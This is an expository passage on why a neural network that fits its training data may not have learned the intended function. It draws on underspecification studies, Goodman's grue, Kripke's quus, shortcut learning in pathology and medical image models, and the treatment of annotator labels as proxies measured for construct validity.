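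The remaining premise, that a system understands nothing if it performs well only between its examples, is doubtful. Freeborn gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who could predict the positions of planets by interpolating between his observations but did not grasp the principle behind the pattern. Freeborn credits him with some understanding, though much less than Kepler, who derived the positions from ellipses. Whether a system's outputs mean anything is a separate question from whether it understands. A thermometer maker can mark the freezing and boiling points of water and divide the space between them evenly. Readings between the two marks are interpolations, but they are still good evidence of the temperature.

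Success far outside the examples doesn't give a network's outputs meaning either. A network that had learned the counting rule perfectly would fill in an outline equally well whether its users took the outline for a lake or a tumour, just as the squaring network could serve a tiler or a gambler. A perfect score on the grid puzzles wouldn't supply meaning, because the yellow cells in a correct answer don't stand for anything.

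## When a network fits its data, which function has it learned?

Training examples rarely determine a single function. Suppose a function takes four yes-or-no inputs and returns yes or no. The inputs can combine in 16 ways, and a function assigns an answer to each combination, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible functions. If the training examples cover 12 of the combinations, four answers remain open, so 2⁴ = 16 functions fit all the examples. For each combination the examples don't cover, eight of those functions return yes and eight return no.

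Holding back test data doesn't change the number of functions that fit. A developer who trains on nine of the known cases and tests on the other three still knows only 12 answers, so the same 16 functions pass both training and test. With realistic inputs, far more cases are unknown. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images of 784 black or white pixels, a number with 237 digits, so a million examples leave the answers for almost all of them unknown.

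Averaged over the 16 functions, every way of filling in the four missing answers gets two of them right. This is a small instance of the no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely stated, the theorem is that no learning algorithm can beat another on average if any function could have produced the data (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*). A method that does better than chance must therefore favour some of the functions that fit the data over others, and this preference is called its inductive bias.

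Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, give an example with photographs. Birds tend to appear in nature and cars in cities, so either the object or the background is often enough to predict the label. If the two always go together in training, at least four functions fit:

| Function | Bird in nature | Car in a city | Bird in a city | Car in nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
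| Go by the shape | bird | car | bird | car |
| Go by the background | bird | car | car | bird |
| "Bird" only if both suggest it | bird | car | car | car |
| "Bird" if either suggests it | bird | car | bird | bird |

Test photographs from the same collection fall only in the two columns where all four functions agree, so we can't use them to tell which function the network has learned. We also can't tell from the photographs which function the developers want. Shape seems obviously the right guide for birds, but Teney and colleagues point out that colour or texture may be better for traffic signs or medical images.

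### Grue and quus

Philosophers discussed this problem before anyone had trained a network on photographs. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue.

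Goodman argued that grue can't be rejected as contrived just because its definition includes a date, since which definitions need a date depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" be the same as "grue" with the colours swapped. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue for things examined before the date and bleen for the rest. Goodman's own solution was to favour "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that people have relied on it in many past predictions and never on "grue".

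Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), used a similar case to ask what meaning is. In his example, someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", a rule that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, the right answer is 5. Every sum the person had done before fits both rules. Kripke argues that the person's disposition to answer 125 doesn't settle which rule they meant, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and what someone means by "plus" determines what they ought to answer, not just what they will answer.

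Goodman's problem applies to networks almost unchanged. The training examples correspond to the examined emeralds, and inductive bias corresponds to entrenchment. But a trained network's parameters fix its output for every input, so a developer can enter 68 and 57 and read the result instead of guessing how the network will continue.

Kripke's question remains even then. If the network returns 5 for 68 + 57, it may be adding incorrectly or computing quus correctly, and more data don't settle which. Including 68 + 57 = 125 in the examples rules out this version of quus but not one that departs from addition at 1,000, and even a complete list of sums would not explain what makes addition the rule that someone meant. Kripke argued that whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on what its designer intended. Engineers can therefore call a network's output an error when it differs from the function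 they intended, but Kripke's question then applies to the engineers, since something must make addition the rule they had in mind.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that the choice among functions that fit the data matters in practice. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

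D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a textbook epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 1.25 with D = 1 and β = 0.3 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.25 a day, but in the model about 2% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 53% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data, the predicted peak depended on the starting value of D in gradient descent. They had generated the data from the same model, so neither bad data nor a wrong model caused this.

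In their experiments with networks, they varied only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the starting values of the parameters. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. They also took a larger network, already trained on another huge image collection, and trained 30 copies of it further on ImageNet. They then ran stress tests on all the copies, using inputs designed to reveal differences that ordinary test data miss. The table gives each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

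| Test images | ResNet-50 | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary images, but the spread in scores among the ResNet-50 copies was over twenty times as large on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on corrupted ones. Copies with equal scores could also give different answers. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on about 25% of ordinary images of the objects used in the last test, and on 51% of the images showing them in unusual settings.

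In the medical example, researchers used images from four types of camera to train ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. When the researchers tested them on 287 images from a fifth type of camera, accuracy varied more between copies than it did on the 3,712 ordinary test images. The smaller sample did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007).

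The researchers also compared the probabilities from two of these networks with how often the disease was actually present. The two networks' results were nearly identical for the familiar cameras but clearly different for the new one. The same output, with the same conventional meaning, could therefore be equally good evidence of disease from either network in a clinic with a familiar camera, but much better evidence from one network than from the other in a clinic with the new camera.

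The researchers also trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they differed in how much they relied on stereotypes about who does which job. The correlation between a version's tendency to link female pronouns with a profession and the share of women in that profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

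D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these cases from ones where the wrong function predicts the data best. They cite a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions that doctors considered cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs did not show, so even the best predictor for those data would use the ink, and every copy should have the same defect. If copies differ, the data allowed a better function, but training did not reliably find it.

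Teney and colleagues turned the idea into a formal definition. Let H be the set of all models that a network can become with different parameters, and let H′ be the largest subset of H that meets three conditions:

- Each model's loss on the training data is below a small number, ε_tr.
- Each model's loss on held-out data is below another small number, ε_val.
- Any two different models in the subset give different yes-or-no answers to almost every input from outside the training distribution.

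The degree of underspecification is the volume of H′ divided by the volume of H. The last condition is too strict if read literally. With only two possible answers, at least two of any three models must agree on each input, so no more than two models can all disagree with one another almost everywhere. The definition is more useful as a guide to what to look for, namely how much room the data leave for models that agree on familiar inputs and differ on others.

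Teney and colleagues train several models together, penalise them for responding to the same changes in the input, and see how many can still fit the data. In a test with questions about pictures, such as whether a man next to a hammer is wearing glasses, three models gave the same answers on most training and held-out data but relied on different parts of the image. Developers cannot use held-out accuracy to choose between such models, so they need something else, such as expert knowledge or data from other sources.

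### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Shortcut learning is when a network does well on ordinary tests by using a signal that has little to do with the intended task. D'Amour and colleagues credit Geirhos and colleagues (2020) with observing that many functions can predict well on data like the training data, but only some match the intended solution.

Microscope images of tissue are a well-documented case. Laboratories cut, stain and scan samples in different ways, so each hospital's slides have a distinctive look that is irrelevant to the disease. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten pathology foundation models, which are large networks that train on many tissue images and turn a new image into a list of numbers that other programs can use for diagnosis. The test used 2,000 small images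 of tissue from patients with five types of cancer at five medical centres. A simple classifier using the numbers from one model, Phikon-v2, identified the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%.

A diagnosis might not depend on the hospital even if the hospital can be identified from the numbers, so the researchers also examined a classifier's errors. The classifier gives each image the most common cancer type among the images with the most similar numbers. For two cancer types with images from all five hospitals, the researchers checked which of those similar images had led to its errors. If the hospital made no difference, about one in five of these images would have come from the same hospital as the misclassified one. For Phikon-v2, the most similar of these images came from the same hospital more than 95% of the time.

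The researchers summarised each model's behaviour with a robustness index. For every image, they found the 50 others with the most similar numbers and counted how many matched it in cancer type and how many matched it in hospital. The index is the total number of cancer-type matches divided by the total for hospital matches. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2.

A larger study from June 2026 suggests that the problem persists. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, reports that it found weaknesses in all 20 foundation models tested. The researchers could identify the hospital a sample came from using the models' numbers, with 88–98% accuracy. One model had learned to associate a particular hospital with healthy tissue and confidently classified a clearly malignant sample from there as normal. Aignostics, a company that took part, has a commercial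 interest in the problem because it uses the study's benchmark to promote its own model. However, the smaller study by de Jong and colleagues had already suggested the same problem.

General-purpose models can rely on shortcuts in a question's text instead of the image it asks about. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested models on 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians agreed required the accompanying medical image. Without the image, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored only 3.4%, mostly because it refused to answer, which was arguably the best response. *NeuroQA* (2026) cites a finding by Asadi and colleagues that leading models keep 70–99% of their accuracy on medical image questions without the images.

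*MedQA-MM* (2026) cautions that such results do not show that models never use images. But they make a correct answer weak evidence that the model read the image, since it could have answered from cues in the wording or a memory of the question. Image-editing tests provide more direct evidence. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) cites experiments with models that outline a named object in an image. The models often drew an outline even after researchers had edited the object out of the image.

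### Why most rival functions never appear

Trained networks often give correct outputs for new inputs, even when they are large enough to memorise random labels, like the network in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. This would hardly ever happen if training selected at random among the functions that fit the data. Training must therefore favour some of those functions over others.

Suppose the answer equals the first input in all 12 known cases of the opening example. Of the 16 functions that fit these cases, one always copies the first input, and the other 15 copy it with one to four exceptions. A method biased toward functions with short descriptions will select the one without exceptions, and it will be right if the world tends to follow simple rules.

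Suppose such a preference limits a method to functions that it can describe with 20 binary digits. There are at most 2²⁰ of these functions, or about a million. A function that is wrong for at least 10% of inputs has at most a 0.9²⁰⁰ chance, or about 7 in 10 billion, of fitting 200 independent examples by luck. The chance that any of the million functions is this inaccurate and still fits all 200 examples is therefore below 1 in 1,000. If one of them does fit all 200, it is very likely to be right for at least 90% of new inputs from the same source.

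The guarantee depends on the list being short and chosen before the method sees the data. Simplicity matters here only because it keeps the list short. A large network has no such list, but a similar argument applies if its training strongly favours a small share of the functions it could compute.

Varied data narrow the choice further. All four functions in the table would still fit after a million more photographs of birds in nature. But one correctly labelled photograph of a bird in a city rules out both the function that uses only the background and the one that requires both signs. A photograph of a car in nature then rules out the function that calls anything with either sign a bird, leaving only the one that uses shape.

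The pathology results support this reply. According to BIFOLD, large models that had trained on more diverse data were among the most robust. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), summarising the same group's results, reports a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the amount of training data. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found that several models, including UNI-v2 and Virchow, performed well despite changes of stain and scanner, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. But *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* cites an independent comparison in which the performance of such models still varied appreciably between sites.

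Earlier training can also change which function a network learns. In an experiment in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), an image network learned to tell dogs from cats using data that also contained a shortcut. The network relied on the shortcut when it started from random parameters, but relied more on the animals when it had already been trained on ImageNet, which includes many dogs and cats.

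### When training favours the wrong function

A preference for simple functions does not necessarily favor the intended function. In the bird and car example, let s describe the shape in a photograph, with +1 for a bird and −1 for a car, and let b describe the background, with +3 for nature and −3 for a city. The background has larger values because it fills more of the picture. A tiny network computes f = w₁s + w₂b and should return +1 for birds and −1 for cars. In the training data, every bird appears in nature and every car in a city, so any pair of weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fits perfectly.

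Because the values of b are three times as large as those of s, gradient descent moves w₂ three times as fast as w₁. Starting from zero, it ends at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. Of all the pairs that fit, this one has the smallest sum of squared weights, a common measure of simplicity. But the network relies mainly on the background because it is the stronger signal, so for a bird in a city the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which means "car".

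The learned function also depends on the starting weights. If w₁ starts at 1 and w₂ at 0, as though earlier training had taught the network about shapes, the loss is already zero and the weights never change. The bird in the city then gets the correct output of +1. If w₁ starts at 0.4 instead, the final output for that bird is −0.08, and if it starts at 0.5, the output is +0.1. A small random difference in the starting weights can therefore decide whether the output has the correct sign, even though all these networks fit the training data perfectly.

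Planetary motion is a useful test of larger networks because physicists know the underlying law. Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and looked for a formula that summarised its answers, but got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, and distance did not appear. The same method recovered Newton's law from a comparison model trained on the true masses, relative positions and velocities.

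Vafa and colleagues found a related weakness in networks that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. When the networks were trained further to reconstruct the board, their reconstructions were often wrong but still allowed the correct legal next moves. The original training had rewarded predicting the next move, so differences between boards that allow the same moves had little effect on the loss.

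Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with the planets to the network's design. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and nothing in its initial parameters marked neighbouring positions as close together. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the networks could use. When a network could use 100 positions, a simple formula applied to its internal numbers recovered the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, as in Kepler's account. When it could use only two, the same technique recovered Newton's gravitational force almost perfectly.

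The networks that could use more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer who chose by prediction error would have chosen a Keplerian network over a Newtonian one. Liu and colleagues obtained the Newtonian version because they already knew that Newton's law depends only on a planet's current state. Two successive positions are enough to determine that state, so they restricted the network to two.

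The effect of the 7,000 symbols recalls Goodman's point about "green" and "grue". Which function is simplest depends on the terms available for describing it. For a network, those terms depend on how developers encode the inputs, design the layers and set the starting parameters. Among functions that fit the same data, the simplest for a network may therefore differ from the simplest for a person.

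Developers can vary hospitals, cameras and backgrounds because they have thought of them as possible shortcuts. An unintended function that nobody has considered keeps fitting the data until some example distinguishes it from the intended one. With human labels, there may be no such example. If one pathologist labels all the slides, the function "what this pathologist would say" fits every label, including the wrong ones, however varied the slides are.

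## When the labels are human judgements, what does the output report?

If a pathologist mislabels a slide, further tests on the tissue may reveal the mistake. Many labels can't be checked this way. Developers who want a network to recognise anger or offensiveness usually pay people to judge thousands of examples, and use those judgements as the only labels. A perfect fit means that the network has matched the judgements, and how much its output reveals about anger depends on how the judgements relate to anger.

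### Why seven votes out of ten become 0.7

Suppose ten annotators look at a photograph of a face, and seven choose "angry" while three choose "not angry". The average of a classifier's negative log likelihood over many labels is called the cross-entropy. If the network outputs q for "angry" and 1 − q for "not angry", its average loss over the ten labels is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The loss is about 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.61 at q = 0.7 and 0.76 at q = 0.9. As q approaches 1, the loss grows without limit because the network gives almost no probability to a label that three people chose. The derivative is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.7. For any split of votes and any number of labels, cross-entropy is lowest when the output for each label equals the probability of that label given the input, which here is the share of annotators who choose it. Mean squared error is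 also lowest there.

Developers often collect only one label per photograph. The best output then depends on the share of "angry" labels among photographs that the network treats alike. If 700 of 1,000 similar faces are labelled "angry", the best single output for all of them is 0.7. A real network only approximates this value, and a large one may instead fit each training label exactly. Developers who collect ten labels per photograph often keep only the majority's choice. If seven of ten people label a face "angry", keeping only that label raises the best output from 0.7 to 1, although the ten opinions are the same.

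An output of 0.7 estimates the chance that another annotator from the same pool, with the same instructions, would choose "angry", not the chance that the person is angry. Suppose researchers interviewed 100 people whose photographs had received 0.7, and 30 of them had been angry. For faces like these, an output of 0.7 would indicate a 30% chance of anger. Users could build that figure into their decoding rule, but they would have to get it from the interviews, because the labels don't contain it.

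An output of 0.7 estimates the share of annotators who would label the face angry, not how angry the person is. If all ten annotators see mild irritation in a face and count it as anger, the best output is 1. If a scarf hides half of a furious person's face, the annotators may split evenly, and the best output is then 0.5.

### Errors that cancel and errors that people share

A network can be more accurate than the people who labelled its training data. Suppose annotators sort photographs into cats and dogs, and each label has a one in five chance of being wrong, whatever the photograph shows. For a clear photograph of a cat, the best output for "cat" is 0.8, which the decoding rule, with a threshold of one half, always turns into "cat". A network that has learned these probabilities is therefore always right, even though only 80% of the labels are. It gains this accuracy by pooling many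 labels, as a vote does. If five people each have an independent 80% chance of being right, their majority is right 94% of the time.

With more categories, a network can tolerate even more random error. If there are ten categories and the errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, the correct label is still the most probable when 80% of the labels are wrong, because it has a probability of 20% and each of the others has about 9%.

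Random errors still distort the output when it is read as a probability. If p is the chance that an animal is a cat and annotators flip one label in five at random, the best output is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p. This stays between 0.2 and 0.8, so a user who acts only on outputs above 0.9 will never act. Someone who knows the error rate can recover p by subtracting 0.2 from the output and dividing by 0.6.

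Mistakes that annotators share affect the output differently. Suppose one face in five is frowning in concentration, and annotators call all of these faces angry but label the rest correctly. Again 80% of the labels are right, but the best output for a concentrating face is now 1, because every annotator calls it "angry". The table compares networks that have learned the most probable label perfectly.

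| | Random errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Network's score on test data with the same kind of labels | 80% | 100% |
| Cases in which the network is actually right | 100% | 80% |

The ordinary test ranks the two networks in the wrong order. Hiring more annotators helps with random errors, but if the new annotators make the same mistake as the old ones, the network only learns it more firmly. Checking for disagreement between annotators doesn't reveal the mistake either, because they all make it.

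Real labels contain both kinds of error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat each label as a measurement, in the way that survey researchers treat an answer to a questionnaire. For annotator i, item j and occasion t, they write the tendency to give the correct label as a sum:

μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

μⱼ stands for the true label of the item, βⱼ for how hard the item is, ρᵢ for the annotator's lasting habits and knowledge, and σᵢⱼₜ for temporary influences such as tiredness. A standard formula converts the sum into a probability. Chew and colleagues illustrate the terms with people checking factual claims. If two annotators both call a false claim about coffee and depression "unverifiable" both times they see it, the error comes from the item's difficulty. An annotator who lacks medical knowledge may get a true claim about vitamin D wrong both times.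 A tired annotator may correctly accept that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then reject the same claim later.

A network normally receives the item but not the annotator's identity or state of mind, so training averages over people and occasions. With enough labels, the passing influences largely cancel, and the lasting habits blend into the average habit of that pool of annotators. The item's difficulty doesn't cancel, because it affects everyone. In the sum above, μⱼ and βⱼ always occur together, so more labels from the same people can't separate the truth about an item from a mistake that everyone makes about it. Chew and colleagues take the annotators' consensus as the true label when they fit the single-truth version of their model, so they can't detect a unanimous mistake.

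### Constructs and proxies

Psychologists faced this problem when they designed tests for attributes such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) call such an attribute a construct. A proxy is the observable quantity that researchers record in its place, and construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is named after.

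Cronbach and Meehl's example of a poor standard is a psychiatrist who rates patients for "compulsive rigidity". He judges one easy-going man rigid, partly because the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. A researcher might validate a simple test, such as whether patients count the dots in a figure, against the psychiatrist's ratings. They object that counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening a blotter. The term is supposed to describe patients, not the impression they make on psychiatrists. The psychiatrist's rating is another measurement with its own errors, and so is a set of human labels.

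Without a final standard, researchers have to collect evidence from several directions. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that might measure proneness to anxiety or might measure academic ambition. If its scores rise with friends' ratings of tenseness and with how badly electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking, but have almost no relation to social class or career goals, anxiety becomes the better explanation. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this way of thinking to computing. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a study of language models as judges, the components of construct validity that they distinguish include these:

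- Content validity: the measurement covers all the relevant aspects of the construct.
- Convergent validity: it agrees with other measurements of the same construct.
- Predictive validity: it predicts the observable things that the construct should affect.
- Hypothesis validity: it supports what people already know about the construct.

Another component, discriminant validity, requires that a measurement doesn't capture something else instead.

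People can come to trust a measurement over the judgements that first justified it. They first accepted the thermometer because the mercury rose when things felt warmer. Cronbach and Meehl explain that it later replaced the sense of touch as the standard because different observers agreed on its readings, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and a theory of moving particles eventually explained the connection with heat. Similarly, they write, psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence scale because it agreed with schoolteachers' judgements. By 1955, according to Cronbach and Meehl, if three teachers complained about the stupidity of a child with an IQ of 135, psychologists would look for what had distorted the teachers' judgement.

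A network trained on human labels could become more accurate than its annotators, as the thermometer became more accurate than people's sense of warmth. But the evidence for the thermometer's accuracy came from melting points and gas pressures, and more reports of what felt warm, however many, could not have replaced it.

### Health costs, dialect and faces

The best-documented failure of a proxy label involved financial records rather than annotators' judgements. Many American hospitals use a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex health needs. The algorithm's developers used health care costs as the label for health need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared its scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

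Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically for the programme. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm predicted costs reasonably well. But because of unequal access to care, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so an accurate prediction of costs understates Black patients' need. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualify automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

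The researchers then trained new models on the same inputs and changed only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was costs and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the algorithm's manufacturer, and an index that combined health with costs reduced the measured bias by 84%. These results are strong evidence that the choice of label caused most of the problem. The number of recorded conditions is also a proxy, though, since a doctor has to see a patient to diagnose a condition.

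The labels in toxic language datasets were annotators' opinions. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined several widely used collections of tweets labelled for hateful or abusive content. Tweets with features of African American English were more likely to be labelled hateful or abusive, and classifiers trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. This alone doesn't prove an error, because the tweets might have differed in content. So the researchers ran an experiment in which they told some annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in. Those annotators were significantly less likely to rate the same tweets offensive than annotators who weren't told.

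The text hadn't changed, so the original labels had partly reflected what annotators didn't know about the dialect. In a 2022 follow-up by Sap and others, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on such labels learns to predict judgements that depend on what its annotators knew and believed.

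The gap between what a label names and what annotators can see is widest for emotion. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on six emotions, including anger, fear and happiness, and concluded that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But people also express anger in many other ways, depending on culture and situation, and they scowl for other reasons. In a later meta-analysis, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found that the complete facial expression that textbooks predict for an emotion accompanied it about 13% of the time on average, or about 23% counting partial expressions.

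Annotators can still agree that a scowling face looks angry, so this is likely a case of shared error. The output of a network trained on their labels may reliably indicate scowls and what people say about them, while being weak evidence of anger.

European law makes almost the same distinction. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble cites their limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three weaknesses that Barrett and her colleagues had identified in the research. Under the preamble, merely detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, doesn't count as recognising an emotion unless someone uses it to infer one. Changing a network's output label from "scowling" to "angry" could therefore make it unlawful in those settings.

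### Does the model predict something else better?

All three problems came to light after the systems or datasets were in use. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a test that developers could run beforehand. They name at least one acceptable proxy for what they want to predict, and one outcome that the model should not be predicting instead, such as race. The test then has three steps:

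1. Convert the model's score separately into a probability of each outcome, using data set aside for the purpose.
2. For every person, calculate the loss for each outcome.
3. Check whether the loss for the unwanted outcome is higher than the losses for the acceptable ones by more than chance would explain.

Passing the test is evidence that the model predicts the intended outcome better than the unwanted one, but failing is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small.

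Coston applied the test to a model that used applicants' law school admission test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was predicted worse than all three acceptable outcomes for 45.7% of applicants. It failed for race, which was predicted better than all three for 91% of applicants. Another model, trained to hide race, also failed.

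These failures are harder to interpret than they look, because 93% of the people in the data were white. If a score carried no information about anyone, step 1 would turn it into a 93% probability of being white and a 50% probability of above-median grades for every applicant. The average loss would be about 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so race would seem much better predicted even though the score predicted neither. Coston intends the conversion to remove the effects of how common each outcome is, but it can't remove this effect.

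The area under the curve, or AUC, avoids the problem. It is the chance that the model scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. The first model's AUC was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades, so the concern about that model stands. For the model trained to hide race, we can't tell from the test alone whether the failure comes from something the model learned or from the make-up of the data.

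Coston also tested COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The test did not establish that COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than it predicts being under 25. It also narrowly failed to establish that COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than it predicts race (p = 0.0255, against a threshold of 0.025). The larger problem is that re-arrest depends on policing as well as on crime, so even a pass would not have shown that COMPAS predicts reoffending.

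Developers must also think of an unwanted outcome before they can test for it. When the labels are human judgements, the obvious one is that the model learns to predict what annotators would say. To test whether a model predicts anger better than it predicts annotators' opinions about anger, a researcher needs a measure of anger that doesn't come from the annotators.

*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a different kind of check for text. It criticises researchers who measure the distance between two documents in a network's internal numbers and call it "novelty" or "creativity". Like McDermott's program with a part named UNDERSTAND, such a measure gets much of its apparent meaning from its name. Two papers can lie far apart because one has a new idea or merely because it uses different jargon. Li and colleagues propose having a language model rewrite a document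 to remove the claims of novelty but keep the topic, then subtracting the rewritten version's score from the original's. The difference should depend less on topic and style. This works only if the rewriting removes the novelty and nothing else, which someone would also have to check.

### When a language model does the labelling

Researchers increasingly use language models to annotate text. A model can, for instance, label thousands of comments in an afternoon by whether they express respect for authority. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, reviews studies in which such models match or outperform human coders. For example, GPT was more consistent from one run to the next than trained coders were with one another. Pita objects that agreement with people shows only that the model is a reliable coder. A model can reach the right label by relying on words that usually accompany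 the concept being labelled, a form of shortcut learning that an agreement score does not reveal.

In a study that Pita describes, Matz and colleagues asked ChatGPT and human raters to judge romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. Unusually, there was something outside the judgements to compare them with, namely whether the two people had exchanged contact details. The correlation between the model's ratings and the human ratings was between 0.21 and 0.35, but the correlation of either with the outcome was only about 0.12. Both treated negative words as signs of rejection, whereas in these conversations they weakly predicted attraction. If the researchers had validated the model only against human raters, the shared mistake would have counted in its favour. (Exchanging details is itself a proxy for attraction, since some people are just polite.)

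Labelling errors can also produce false findings when they vary with who is speaking. Ashwin and colleagues had four language models code 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using nineteen categories developed by sociologists. The best model averaged 0.41 on F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. For ten of the nineteen categories, the errors depended on who was speaking. For low educational ambition, the errors differed enough between refugees and hosts that they could reverse the apparent relationship between the groups. An ordinary classifier trained on the sociologists' own labels had this problem in only one category, so the task can be done with less of this bias.

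The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the text. Pita compares studies that used GPT-4 to find comments appealing to authority. When researchers asked about each moral value separately, the model found about 15% of the comments that human coders had marked. When others listed all the values together, it marked far too many, and only 13% to 19% of the comments it chose were ones people had chosen. These studies differed in more than the prompt. But in another study, which used a single collection of texts, adding worked examples changed the model from choosing "authority" 96% more often than people did to choosing it 38% less often.

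A language model's ratings of texts can be consistent without matching the views that the writers report. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, had a model rate 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights and support for explainable AI. The people who wrote the submissions had also answered survey questions on the same subjects. The model's ratings were almost identical over five runs, with a consistency of at least 0.994 out of 1, but their correlations with the survey answers were 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability.

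The gap arose partly because the prompt asked whether the text talks about safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the respondent was. It also arose partly because business associations expressed relatively more concern in their public submissions than in the survey, and public authorities expressed less. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina therefore don't treat the survey as the truth. The model may have measured quite well what organisations choose to emphasise in public, but it would be a mistake to call that measurement "concern about safety" and use it as if it were the survey answer.

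Pita proposes splitting each labelling decision into separate questions. To decide whether a text expresses the moral value of care, the model would answer whether the text refers to suffering, whether someone's welfare is at stake, and whether the writer takes a stance on it. It would quote the passage behind each answer, and an explicit rule would combine the answers. A researcher could then check whether the first question alone determined the label, in which case a neutral injury report would count as care. Pita has not yet demonstrated the method, and the rule's weights are still fitted to human labels. The method could show that a model uses the questions a theory requires, but not that people and the model answer them correctly.

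### Properties that depend on what people think

So far, the construct has been distinct from people's opinion of it. Someone could object that this isn't always so. A joke may be offensive to a newspaper's readers simply because they take offence. Philosophers call such properties response-dependent. If the fact consists partly in people's responses, then a network that predicts the responses predicts the fact, and the responses are not merely a proxy for it.

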